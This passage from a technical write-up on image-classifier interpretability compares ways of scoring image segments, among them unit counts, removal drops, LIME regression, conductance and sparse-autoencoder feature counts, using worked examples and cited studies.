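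Adding up the changes in all layers still favours the layers with the most units. This network has 780,736 hidden units from the first convolution to the last fully connected layer. The first convolution contains 37 per cent of them and the last fully connected layer 0.5 per cent, so the total would again mostly measure edges and texture. Averaging the share of units that changed in each layer gives every layer equal weight.

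Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, faced a similar problem when they used activations from several layers to group pixels into segments. They rescaled each layer's activations and divided them by the number of channels plus one. With only shallow layers, the segments followed edges in the picture, while deeper layers produced segments that matched objects more closely.

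Zeiler and Fergus found some evidence that hiding the same part of different objects affects units consistently. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of the face in each, and recorded whether each unit's activation rose or fell. They then counted how often the direction differed between pictures. In layer 5, the disagreement score was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog, so hiding an eye changes the units in a similar way from one dog to the next. In layer 7, the scores were 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random parts, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Five pictures is a small sample, but the result favours counting units in the upper convolutional layers over the fully connected ones.

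### Thresholds, positions and channels

With a threshold of zero, even the faintest change in a unit counts, so the result depends largely on the geometry of the receptive fields. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide, most of the width of a 224-pixel image. Almost any segment can therefore affect almost any active unit, and segments get similar counts. The actual receptive field covers only about 14 per cent of the theoretical area, so a moderate threshold removes many of these faint changes. A very high threshold leaves most segments with a count of zero.

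The threshold can also reverse the ranking of two segments. If hiding one segment changes ten units by 0.3 each, and hiding another changes four units by 2 each, the counts are 10 and 4 at a threshold of 0.1, but 0 and 4 at a threshold of 0.5.

A single threshold for the whole layer favours channels with large activations. Setting a separate threshold for each channel, for example as a fraction of the channel's usual spread over many pictures, removes that advantage. One can also drop the threshold and sum the sizes of the changes. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) did this for an object detector, hiding patches and summing the absolute changes over all positions of each channel. In the two-segment illustration, the sums are 3 and 8, which agrees with the stricter threshold. But channels with large activations still dominate such a sum.

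In a convolutional network, the count also depends on whether each changed channel counts once or once per position. Suppose that hiding a strip of lawn changes a single grass channel at 20 positions, while hiding a dog's face changes six channels at two positions each. The lawn scores 20 and the face 12 if every position counts separately, but the lawn scores 1 and the face 6 if each channel counts once. Counting by position therefore gives a higher score to a segment that changes the same channel over a larger area, while counting by channel depends only on how many different channels change. Neither count shows what the units detect, since one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

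The fill affects a unit count more directly than it affects an output score. A black patch has sharp borders, and early layers contain many edge detectors, so hiding a segment can activate units that were inactive before. The formula counts these units as influenced by the segment even though they respond to the fill. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used blur to limit such artefacts when it hid image patches from a classifier. One can also count only units whose activation falls when the segment is hidden. In a network with ReLU, this excludes every unit that was inactive on the full image.

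### Supporting units and the starting picture

The basic count includes units that lower the class score. In the last hidden layer, these are the units with a negative weight towards the class. Leaving out h5, whose weight is −1, reduces C's count from 4 to 3 and leaves A and B at 1.

Further down the network, a unit has no single weight towards the class, because its activation reaches the score by many routes. The derivative of the class output with respect to the unit can replace that weight. Leino, Sen and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average this derivative over pictures of a class and call it the unit's influence. In a fully connected layer of 4,096 units in the network VGG16, they set all but selected units to zero and tested how well the network still recognised the class. When they chose units by influence, they could match the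 full network with as little as 1 per cent of the layer, or about 41 units, whereas choosing by average activation required at least half of the layer.

The full network recognised 14 per cent of the chainsaw pictures, compared with 71 per cent for the best selection of units by influence and 21 per cent for the best selection by activation. So a unit can be very active without helping much to recognise the class. This is a reason to count only supporting units, and perhaps only those with a substantial influence. The other 99 per cent of units may still contribute in the intact network, since several small groups might each be enough to recognise the class.

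A count can also start from the opposite end. Instead of hiding one segment of the full picture, one shows a single segment in an otherwise hidden picture and counts the units that change:

unit count by adding segment i = number of units with |activation with only segment i shown − activation with everything hidden| > t

In the example network, showing only A switches on h1 and h2, showing only B switches on h2, and showing only C switches on h3, h4 and h5:

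| Version of the count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding from the full picture, all units | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hiding from the full picture, supporting units | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Adding to an empty picture, all units | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Adding to an empty picture, supporting units | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A and B each get credit for h2 only when we add segments, and B and C each get credit for h6 only when we hide them. We therefore miss evidence that the picture contains twice if we only hide segments, and evidence that depends on a combination of segments if we only add them.

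Adding a segment also has a practical drawback, since a lone segment on a grey or black background looks little like a training picture, but the method is still used to study internal features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) starts from a blank image, inserts patches in order of estimated importance, and measures how quickly the activation of a sparse feature recovers. In a vision transformer, ordering the patches by an attribution method restored the activation faster than ordering them by where the feature was active. Each position in a transformer mixes information from the whole picture, so the location of an active unit is a poor guide to the segment that activated it. Hiding or adding the segment and running the network again avoids relying on location.

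### The advantage of large segments

A large segment overlaps the receptive fields of more units than a small one, so it tends to get a higher count whatever it shows. For a square segment with sides of a pixels, the number of affected positions in each channel is roughly

((a + r) / s)²

where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. This ignores the borders of the picture and assumes that every overlap produces a change above the threshold.

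A segment with 60-pixel sides has nine times the area of one with 20-pixel sides. With the actual field widths that Zhou and colleagues measured, the larger segment affects 4.2 times as many positions in the first pooling layer and 2.1 times as many in the last. The ratio shrinks in deeper layers because the fields there are wide even compared with a large segment.

Dividing a unit count by the segment's area would overcorrect for size, because the count grows more slowly than area. The large segment would score 0.47 times as much as the small one in the first pooling layer and 0.23 times as much in the last, so the bias would favor small segments instead. Dividing by area does work for scores that belong to single pixels, and Boubekki and colleagues describe two methods, XRAI and SWAG, that average pixel scores within each segment.

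Comparing a segment with random regions avoids the need for a formula. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* blurred a target patch, or a block of three by three patches around it, and compared the effect on the classifier with the effect of blurring a random patch or block in the same image. For a unit count, one would hide regions of the segment's size and shape elsewhere in the image and subtract their average count from the segment's count. With 60 segments, five such controls per segment raise the number of runs from 61 to 361.

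Some researchers have not corrected for the advantage that large segments have. In *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019) scored each segment by summing the absolute scores of its pixels, and found that this worked better than other ways of combining them. In their main test, they removed segments from the top of the ranking until the network misclassified the picture, then reported the percentage of segments removed. Removing a large segment counts the same as removing a small one, so the test favours rankings that put large segments first.

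### The cost in runs of the network

Like the removal drop, a unit count needs one run per segment and one for the full picture. For 60 segments that makes 61 runs, about a sixteenth of the 1,000 in LIME's default settings. The R version of LIME from tidymodels also uses 1,000 masks by default, with 50 segments, so the count needs about a twentieth as many runs. The LIME implementation from deel-ai defaults to only 150 masks, about 2.5 times the runs that the count needs for 60 segments.

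LIME can run with fewer masks, but its ranking then drifts away from the one it gives with 1,000. Hartley and colleagues measured how often the top segment stayed the same on ImageNet pictures:

| Number of masks | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 49% |
| 75 | 51% | 57% |
| 100 | 56% | 63% |
| 500 | 77% | 81% |

With about as much compute as a unit count uses, LIME picks the same top segment as its own longer run roughly half the time. Part of the mismatch comes from the longer run, which is also a random sample. A unit count has no sampling noise because it uses a fixed list of masks. The list can be fixed because the count tests each segment in only one context, with the other segments either all shown or all hidden.

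The removal drop takes as much computation as the count and doesn't require access to the network's internals. Computation is therefore a reason to prefer either score to LIME, but not to choose the count over the removal drop. Gradient-based methods take less computation than both. The segment scores of Hartley and colleagues take one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of segments. On a 16-frame video clip, this took 0.13 seconds, compared with 1.0 seconds for LIME with 50 masks and 1.5 seconds with 75.

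Hiding pieces one at a time takes longer the more pieces there are. For their occlusion maps, Re Depaolini and Hasson centred a black square on every pixel in turn, in three sizes. A single picture took around two hours across 60 versions of their networks, which they considered too slow for part of their planned analysis. Computing time is hardly a problem with a few dozen segments.

### Earlier methods that trace or rank units

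The methods closest to a unit count date from 2017 to 2020. They select units that matter to the classification and then locate the parts of the image that influence those units.

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, traced the class score back through the network to a set of points in the picture. The procedure starts at the output for the predicted class and works down one layer at a time:

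1. In a fully connected layer, multiply each activation in the layer below by its weight towards the selected unit. Keep every unit with a positive product.
2. In a convolutional layer, multiply the activations in the selected unit's window by the filter weights and add up the products for each channel. Keep only the channel with the largest sum.
3. In a pooling layer, move to the position with the largest activation in the window.
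4. Merge paths that arrive at the same unit, and continue until they reach the pixels.

Where a network has a shortcut around some layers, as ResNets do, the trace follows whichever branch contributed more. The trace produces points, which Mopuri and colleagues call fixations. They blurred the points into a heat map or drew a box around them, but one could also count the points in each segment. This count would include only supporting paths, and one forward pass plus the tracing would be enough for all segments.

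The score would still differ from a unit count, because merging discards the number of paths. In the example network, the trace selects every unit except h5. It reaches C through h3, h4 and h6, but these paths merge into a single point, so A, B and C get one point each. In a real picture, a segment has many pixels and can collect many points, so the score measures how widely the evidence is spread within the segment. Before drawing boxes, Mopuri and colleagues also removed any point that had fewer than 5 per cent of all points within about a tenth of the picture's diagonal. A small, isolated segment could lose its whole score at that step.

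Mopuri and colleagues tested the boxes on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, counting a box as correct if the predicted class was right and the overlap with a hand-drawn box was at least half of their combined area. The error rate for VGG-16 was 55.2 per cent, slightly below Grad-CAM's 56.5 per cent. For ResNet-101 it was 54.3 per cent, higher than the 48.3 per cent for CAM, which builds a heat map from the top layer's channels and their weights for the class. These figures measure how well the points cover the object, but a network may rely on the background. In two further examples, the researchers added faint noise that made the network assign a wrong class, and the points still fell on the object. They present this as robustness, but it is less obviously a strength for someone trying to find out why the network chose the wrong class.

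*Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2017) ranks hidden units by importance before locating the image patches they correspond to. It offers four measures of a unit's importance: the sum or variance of its activations, and the sum or variance of its outgoing weights. It takes the top five units in each of three middle layers of VGG-16 and maps each one back to a patch of the image. A second classifier then labels the patch, for example as an eye, an ear or a paw. Konam and colleagues avoided the last layers because patches there cover most of the image.

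On 360 pictures of polar bears, dogs and people, 93 per cent of the patches chosen by activation sum contained some part of the object, compared with 54 per cent for random units. This is an easy standard to meet, and the four measures scored almost the same, between 91 and 93 per cent. None of them uses the class score. The paper suggests, as future work, blocking the chosen patches and checking whether the class score changes. Ranking segments by how many of the 15 patches they overlap would also produce many ties.

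Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, combined APPLE with LIME's idea of testing many variants of one picture. They made 50 copies, multiplied each pixel by a random number close to 1, and ranked units in two ways. Activation-output correlation measures how closely a unit's activation follows the network's output across the copies, ignoring the sign, so a unit that lowers the output can rank as high as one that raises it. Activation precision discards weakly active units and favours the remaining units whose activation varies least. This is almost the opposite of a unit count, where changes in activation raise the score, although the disturbance here is faint noise instead of a missing segment.

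The top five patches per layer contained part of a person 93 per cent of the time for correlation and 96 per cent for precision, compared with 91 to 94 per cent for APPLE's four measures. The averages cover only five test pictures, too few to tell which method is better.

The method in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2020) comes closest to an explicit count. It first finds a small set of pixels that satisfies constraints on the network's hidden units. It then scores each of these pixels by adding up the importance scores, computed with integrated gradients, of the first-layer units whose receptive fields contain that pixel. If every importance score were 1, the sum would be the number of such units. Taken over the whole layer, that number would be nearly the same for every pixel away from the image's edges, because a convolutional network applies each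 filter at regular intervals. Nearly all the differences between pixels in a whole-layer sum would therefore come from the importance scores.

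## Whether to count neurons, channels or learned sparse features

A unit count treats every hidden unit, or neuron, as one piece of evidence, but units and features do not match one to one. Several units can detect the same feature, which is then counted several times. A single unit can also respond to unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a change in its activation does not show which of them the segment contained. Researchers call this second problem polysemanticity. The usual explanation, described in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, so the features overlap.

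### Channels that detect the same thing

One remedy for duplicates is to label each channel and count the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, collected pictures with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each channel, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They then enlarged its activation map to the size of the picture and compared the area above the threshold with the labelled regions:

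overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A channel that scores above 0.04 for at least one concept counts as a detector and is labeled with its highest-scoring concept. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different labels, so ten channels labeled "dog" count as one.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and the labels are imperfect. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people could interpret 194 of the 256 channels. Raters approved 71 per cent of the automatic labels for these channels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. Each channel also keeps only one label, which hides polysemanticity, where a channel responds to several unrelated concepts.

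Among the networks tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few beyond that. So past some width, a unit count can keep growing while the number of nameable concepts stays about the same. The extra channels may duplicate others or detect things missing from the list of concepts.

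To test whether individual channels are special, Zhou and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 channels, replacing each channel with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation removed 80 per cent of the unique detectors, even though it loses no information and a network that undoes it in the next step has exactly the same outputs. This supports counting channels rather than arbitrary mixtures of them.

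A weakness of unit counts is that they can change when the channels are rotated. Suppose that hiding a segment changes one channel by 1 and no others. After a random rotation, the change spreads over all 256 channels, at about 0.06 each. The count falls from 1 to 0 with a threshold of 0.5, but rises from 1 to roughly 220 with a threshold of 0.01. The removal drop and the regression weights stay the same because they depend only on the output.

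### Weighting units by conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) to measure how much of a prediction passes through a given unit. It builds on integrated gradients, which follow a straight path from the filled picture to the original. For unit h and segment i,

conductance = sum over the segment's pixels of (pixel − fill pixel) × average along the path of (∂score/∂h × ∂h/∂pixel)

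Of the two derivatives, the first measures how strongly the unit affects the class score, and the second measures how strongly the pixel affects the unit. The influence measure of Leino and colleagues uses only the first, so a unit can have high influence even if the segment barely changes its activation.

In the example network, A, B and C rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. The unit h6, computed as max(B + C − 1, 0), stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second, with B and C contributing equally. The unit h2 is the maximum of A and B, which are always tied, and each gets half of its contribution in the table.

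| Hidden unit | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Adding up a segment's conductance over all units in a layer always gives its integrated gradient. The sum therefore divides the output among the segments and no longer counts units. One can still get a count by including only units whose conductance for the segment exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, A and B score 2 and C scores 3. Using conductance excludes h5, a unit that lowers the class score, but still counts h3 and h4 separately even though they respond to exactly the same thing.

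### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Most of the work on images uses vision transformers, where each layer holds one list of numbers, or activation vector, per patch. For an activation vector x, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compute

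f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The entries of f(x) are the activations of the sparse features. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active directions plus a constant vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise

(squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the entries of f(x))

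The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes most entries to exactly zero, because a feature stays active only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds. Stevens and colleagues also keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

One sparse autoencoder turns the 768 numbers for each image patch into 24,576 features. It was trained on 100 million patch activations from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. To test a feature, the researchers change its activation, reconstruct the vector, add back the original reconstruction error and run the rest of the model. When they suppressed a feature for yellow feathers in a picture of a tropical kingbird, a classifier's prediction changed to grey kingbird, a similar species without the yellow chest. The same edit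 could identify which of a segment's features affect the class score.

Sparse features give access to more concepts than neurons do, partly because there are many more of them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set individual neurons and features in CLIP's last layer to high values and recorded which words the model then matched with the picture. A quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50 words from a vocabulary of 5,000, and a quarter of the features to about 550. But the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the number of words per feature was lower than the number per neuron. Only 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested concentrated the output on a small set of words. A plain count also includes the others, which may have little effect, may work only in combination, or may stand for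 things the vocabulary has no word for.

### Counting the features in a patch

The number of active features in a patch is the number of entries of f(x) above zero, which researchers call L0. For a segment that covers several patches, one can count each feature once if it is active in at least one of them:

local feature count of segment i = number of features with activation above t in at least one patch of segment i

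One run of the network is enough to score every segment, without hiding any part of the image. But the patches rarely follow the segments' outlines, so some patches overlap two segments.

The count depends heavily on the layer and the sparsity penalty. Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on a version of CLIP that cuts each picture into 49 patches. The table gives the average number of active features per position for selected layers, numbered from 0. The percentages are the share of activation variance that the reconstruction captures.

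| Layer | Penalty 0.0001 | Penalty 0.00005 | Penalty 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 (89%) | 160 (94%) | 598 (99%) |
| 1 | 250 (82%) | 593 (91%) | 1,479 (98%) |
| 3 | 417 (78%) | 973 (89%) | 1,978 (98%) |
| 5 | 368 (77%) | 930 (88%) | 1,841 (98%) |

Cutting the penalty to a tenth multiplies the count by ten in layer 0 and by almost five in layer 3. Layer 3 has about seven times as many active features as layer 0 at the largest penalty and about three times as many at the smallest. When both layers are reconstructed with 89 per cent accuracy, layer 3 has 17 times as many. A patch therefore has no single feature count. The ranking of segments within one picture could still be stable if the penalty changes all counts in proportion, but these averages don't show whether it does.

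Some autoencoders use a Top-K rule, which keeps a fixed number, such as 64, of the largest activations in each patch and sets the rest to zero. Every patch then has the same number of active features, so only which features are active can distinguish two segments of equal size.

Feature counts also depend on position. Joseph and colleagues found more active features in patches near the centre of the picture, in every layer, and suggest that the centre holds more information. That is plausible for photographs of objects, but the higher counts raise the scores of central segments regardless of what the classifier uses. Subtracting the average count for each position over many pictures would remove this bias.

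Many sparse features can also be active at once in a single image patch. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit, reports more than 500 active features per patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per piece of text in the language model GPT-2 Small. Two of their possible explanations are that each patch has more to represent, because a picture has only about 50 patches while GPT-2 processes 1,024 pieces of text, and that training methods designed for language do not suit images. Their Top-K autoencoders with 64 or 128 active features still contained polysemantic features, so moving from neurons to sparse features reduces that problem without eliminating it.

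### Dictionary size and feature splitting

A larger dictionary can raise or lower the count. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, so the blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined features, although they add no information.

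The choice of dictionary could change a ranking. Suppose a second segment shows an oak leaf, which activates one "leaf" feature in the small dictionary, so the blue square leads by 2 to 1. If the larger dictionary replaces "leaf" with features for different kinds of leaf, the segments tie at 1. If it keeps "leaf" and adds "oak leaf", the leaf leads by 2 to 1.

Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for GPT-2. Some captured information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and adding them improved the reconstruction but raised the number of active features. Others overlapped with existing features, and swapping them in lowered the number of active features on average. When the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of its features represent new concepts, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

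Specialised features can also leave gaps in general ones. A feature for dogs may not activate on dalmatians because a dalmatian feature already covers them, a problem known as absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

There is less evidence from images, but it agrees. *Med-SegLens* (2026) studied a model that outlines structures in medical scans, comparing dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the layer. The middle size worked best. The smallest had broad, mixed features, while the largest split features into fragments and left many that were never active. For CLIP, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that larger dictionaries and fewer active features each produced more features with a single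 meaning.

The available measures of interpretability disagree, so they don't offer a clear way to choose a dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model guess a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's activation on other patches. They scored the feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across three image datasets and three vision models, the standard measures did not correlate with this score or with one another. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For segment scores, a sensible minimum is to check that the ranking holds when the dictionary changes.

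### Active in one patch, caused by another

The local feature count assumes that a feature active in a patch responds to what that patch shows. This assumption can fail in a vision transformer because attention moves information between patches.

A unit count avoids the problem, and it works equally well with sparse features in place of hidden units:

feature response count of segment i = number of features whose largest activation anywhere in the picture changes by more than t when segment i is hidden

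Unlike the local count, it needs one run per segment and depends on the fill.

The insertion test in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* showed an advantage for ranking patches by their contribution to a feature, and this advantage held across the layers of a large CLIP model. The researchers trained an autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches and compared four ways of estimating the contributions, including KernelSHAP. The best was AttnLRP, which passes the activation backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. The contribution ranking helped a little even for features that were active in the right place.

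In one picture, a feature for despair was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but it depended on a frowning face together with spilled pills. A local count assigns importance to the floor, while hiding segments one at a time would assign it to both the face and the pills, if the feature needs both.

The researchers also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features active away from their cause were rare before layer 9, where all of them belonged to the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole picture. Their share peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. This figure is rough because the judgement was subjective and covered one model, but the trend fits the way attention mixes patches layer by layer.

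### Features outside the segments and in the background

Transformers also store information in tokens that no segment covers. Some versions of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, have four register tokens, which are extra vectors like the class token. Researchers added them because about 2 per cent of the patches in the original model had unusually large activation vectors. These patches were mostly in plain background and seemed to store information about the whole picture.

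Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate autoencoders on the registers and on these background patches in layer 8 of the small DINOv2 models. Register features mostly matched objects and other high-level concepts, while features of the background patches mostly matched texture and structure. Zeroing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's representation and the original by 48.17 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for the same edit to the background patches.

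The contrast does not show that the registers' most active features are the important ones. Removing the five least active register features caused nearly the same damage, 47.05 per cent, so which features were removed hardly mattered. Replacing a single register with its average had almost no effect, while replacing two caused a sharp drop. Together, these results show that the model depends on its registers as a group. The two edits being contrasted also used different models, since the registers largely suppress the unusual background patches.

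The small effect of features in the background is the more useful result for segment scores. A patch of sky can have many active features that barely affect the rest of the model, and a local count would still include them. A local count would also omit everything in the registers and the class token, whereas a feature response count can include those positions.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied what individual features represent by changing them and turning the result back into a picture. They multiply the activation z of a feature by a factor γ and shift the patch's activation vector accordingly:

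new vector = old vector + (γ − 1) × z × feature direction

A decoder then reconstructs the picture from all the patches. In one case, the examples where a feature was most and least active suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, or perhaps the pose of the tail. Increasing the feature turned the tail bright white, which showed that it represented pale feathers.

They tested such explanations by asking a language model which of two similar pictures would activate a feature more. Adding the edited pictures to ordinary examples improved its accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The edits moved the target feature in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time for features of single patches, compared with 87.0 per cent for features of the class token.

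Gu and colleagues also traced class-token features back to the patch features that support them. These patch features differed in location and meaning, representing such things as colour, shape or the presence of an object. Combining at least 32 of them changed the target more selectively than following the raw gradient. One class-token feature that matters to the classification can thus correspond to dozens of patch features, so the number of features counted in the patches can differ greatly from the number counted in the class token.

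### Which unit suits which question

Counting individual hidden units measures how far a segment's effect spreads through a layer, since each position counts separately. In a convolutional network, counting channels is a better way to measure the variety of patterns a segment affects, and labels can be used to merge obvious duplicates. Neither count measures support for the class. Conductance does, but the drop in the score when the segment is removed measures the segment's contribution more directly and doesn't require choosing a layer.

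Sparse features are most useful for identifying what kinds of visual content a segment contributes, especially in a vision transformer, whose neurons are hard to interpret individually. The feature response count is safer than the local count, which describes what the network represents at a place rather than what the classification depends on. The local count takes only one run, however, and works best in early layers, where few features are active away from the image content that causes them. Either count can be compared only between segments scored with the same layer, autoencoder and threshold.

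## What each score assumes about how evidence is combined

A class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so we can write the removal drop, the regression weight and the unit count as sums over the same hidden units. This makes it easy to see what information each one uses.

### Three sums over the same units

Let h_u(z) be the activation of unit u under mask z, and let w_u be the unit's weight towards the class. Then

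class score = b + sum over units of w_u × h_u(z)

where b is a constant. Let Δ_ui be the activation of unit u with everything shown minus its activation with only segment i hidden. Subtracting the two class scores cancels b and leaves

removal drop of segment i = sum over units of w_u × Δ_ui

The regression weight splits up in the same way, because least squares computes each coefficient as a weighted sum of the network's outputs. In the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui use, the coefficients are (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy, where Z contains the masks, W their weights and y the outputs. Everything in front of y depends only on the masks. One can therefore fit the regression to each unit's activation separately, using the same masks, and combine the results:

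regression weight of segment i = sum over units of w_u × β_ui

Here β_ui is the segment's regression weight for unit u. The constant b affects only the intercept. LIME's limit requires many masks, but this equation is exact for any sample large enough to fit the regression without a ridge penalty.

In the same notation, the unit count is

unit count of segment i = sum over units of (1 if |Δ_ui| > t, otherwise 0)

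The counting-based score starts from the same changes as the removal drop but replaces each product with 1 or 0. This discards the sign of the effect, the unit's weight and the size of the change. Both scores also evaluate each segment in only one context, with all other segments visible.

The table applies the three formulas to the example network, with uniform masks for the regression.

| Hidden unit | Weight | Δ for A | Δ for B | Δ for C | β for A | β for B | β for C |
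|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted sum | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit count | | 1 | 1 | 4 | | | |

C's lead first appears when we ignore the sign of each product. The removal drops for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 3, and without the signs they become 3, 2 and 5. If we also ignore the weights, they become 1, 1 and 4. The size of the changes makes no difference here because every activation is 0 or 1.

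The count limits the removal drop. If no weight is larger than W and no change is larger than M, the drop is at most count × W × M, plus a remainder from changes below the threshold. In the example, W is 3 and M is 1, so the limit is 3 for A and B and 12 for C. A low count in the last hidden layer therefore rules out a large removal drop, but when the count is high, the drop can be anything up to the limit. The count does not limit the regression weight in this way, since that weight also depends on masks that the count does not use.

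All this applies only to the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, a derivative must replace the weight, and it gives the exact drop only if the rest of the network responds linearly to the change.

### How units combine two segments

Any unit's response to the masks is a sum of terms, each active only when all the segments in some set are visible. For h2, the sum is A + B − AB. Sarpong and Commey describe the underlying result from game theory, where these terms are called unanimity games. When a term has two or more segments, the removal drop gives each segment the full coefficient, while regression with uniform masks or the Shapley kernel gives each only a share. Only these terms can make the two scores differ.

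The table shows the scores for four simple arrangements, in which every unit has a weight of 1 or −1.

| Arrangement | Removal drop | Regression weight | Unit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit responds to one segment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two segments activates a unit | 0 for each | 1/2 for each | 0 for each |
| A unit needs both segments | 1 for each | 1/2 for each | 1 for each |
| One segment activates a supporting and an opposing unit | 0 | 0 | 2 |

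When each unit responds to only one segment, the segments' effects add independently and the class score is exactly linear in the mask. The removal drop then equals the regression weight for every kernel. The count can still differ. For example, h1 gives A a count of 1 but a contribution of 3.

Neither the removal drop nor the count gives A or B credit for h2, because either one alone keeps the unit active. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate this problem in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a small network whose output is 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the derivatives are also zero.

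DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a fully hidden picture, and passes the differences back through the network. The sum inside h falls from 1 to −1, a change of 2, while h falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT therefore halves each input's effect and assigns 1/2 to each, the same as regression. The shares shrink with more substitutes, so three interchangeable segments each get 1/4 under uniform masks or 1/3 as Shapley values. Their removal drops and counts remain zero, even though each of the three segments supplies the evidence.

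Regression splits the credit for h6 between B and C, but the removal drop gives each of them full credit because it measures each segment's effect with all the others present. Sarpong and Commey use the product of two inputs to show that the division of credit depends on the starting point. If both inputs start at zero, each gets half the credit, but if the first is already present, the second gets all of it.

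The two partners may also differ in strength, as when a unit's activation is the smaller of two signals with strengths 1 and 3. Hiding either signal lowers the activation from 1 to 0, so the count and the removal drop treat the two equally, and regression gives each half the credit. Integrated gradients, which increase both signals together from zero, give all the credit to the weaker one because it is the smaller throughout. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

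Opposing units such as h5 cause the largest errors in a count. A segment that activates ten units with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of −1 has a count of 20 but no effect on the score. Counting supporting and opposing units separately preserves more information. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly separate positive and negative contributions in one version of DeepLIFT, because a unit's inputs can matter even when they cancel each other.

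### When the rankings must agree

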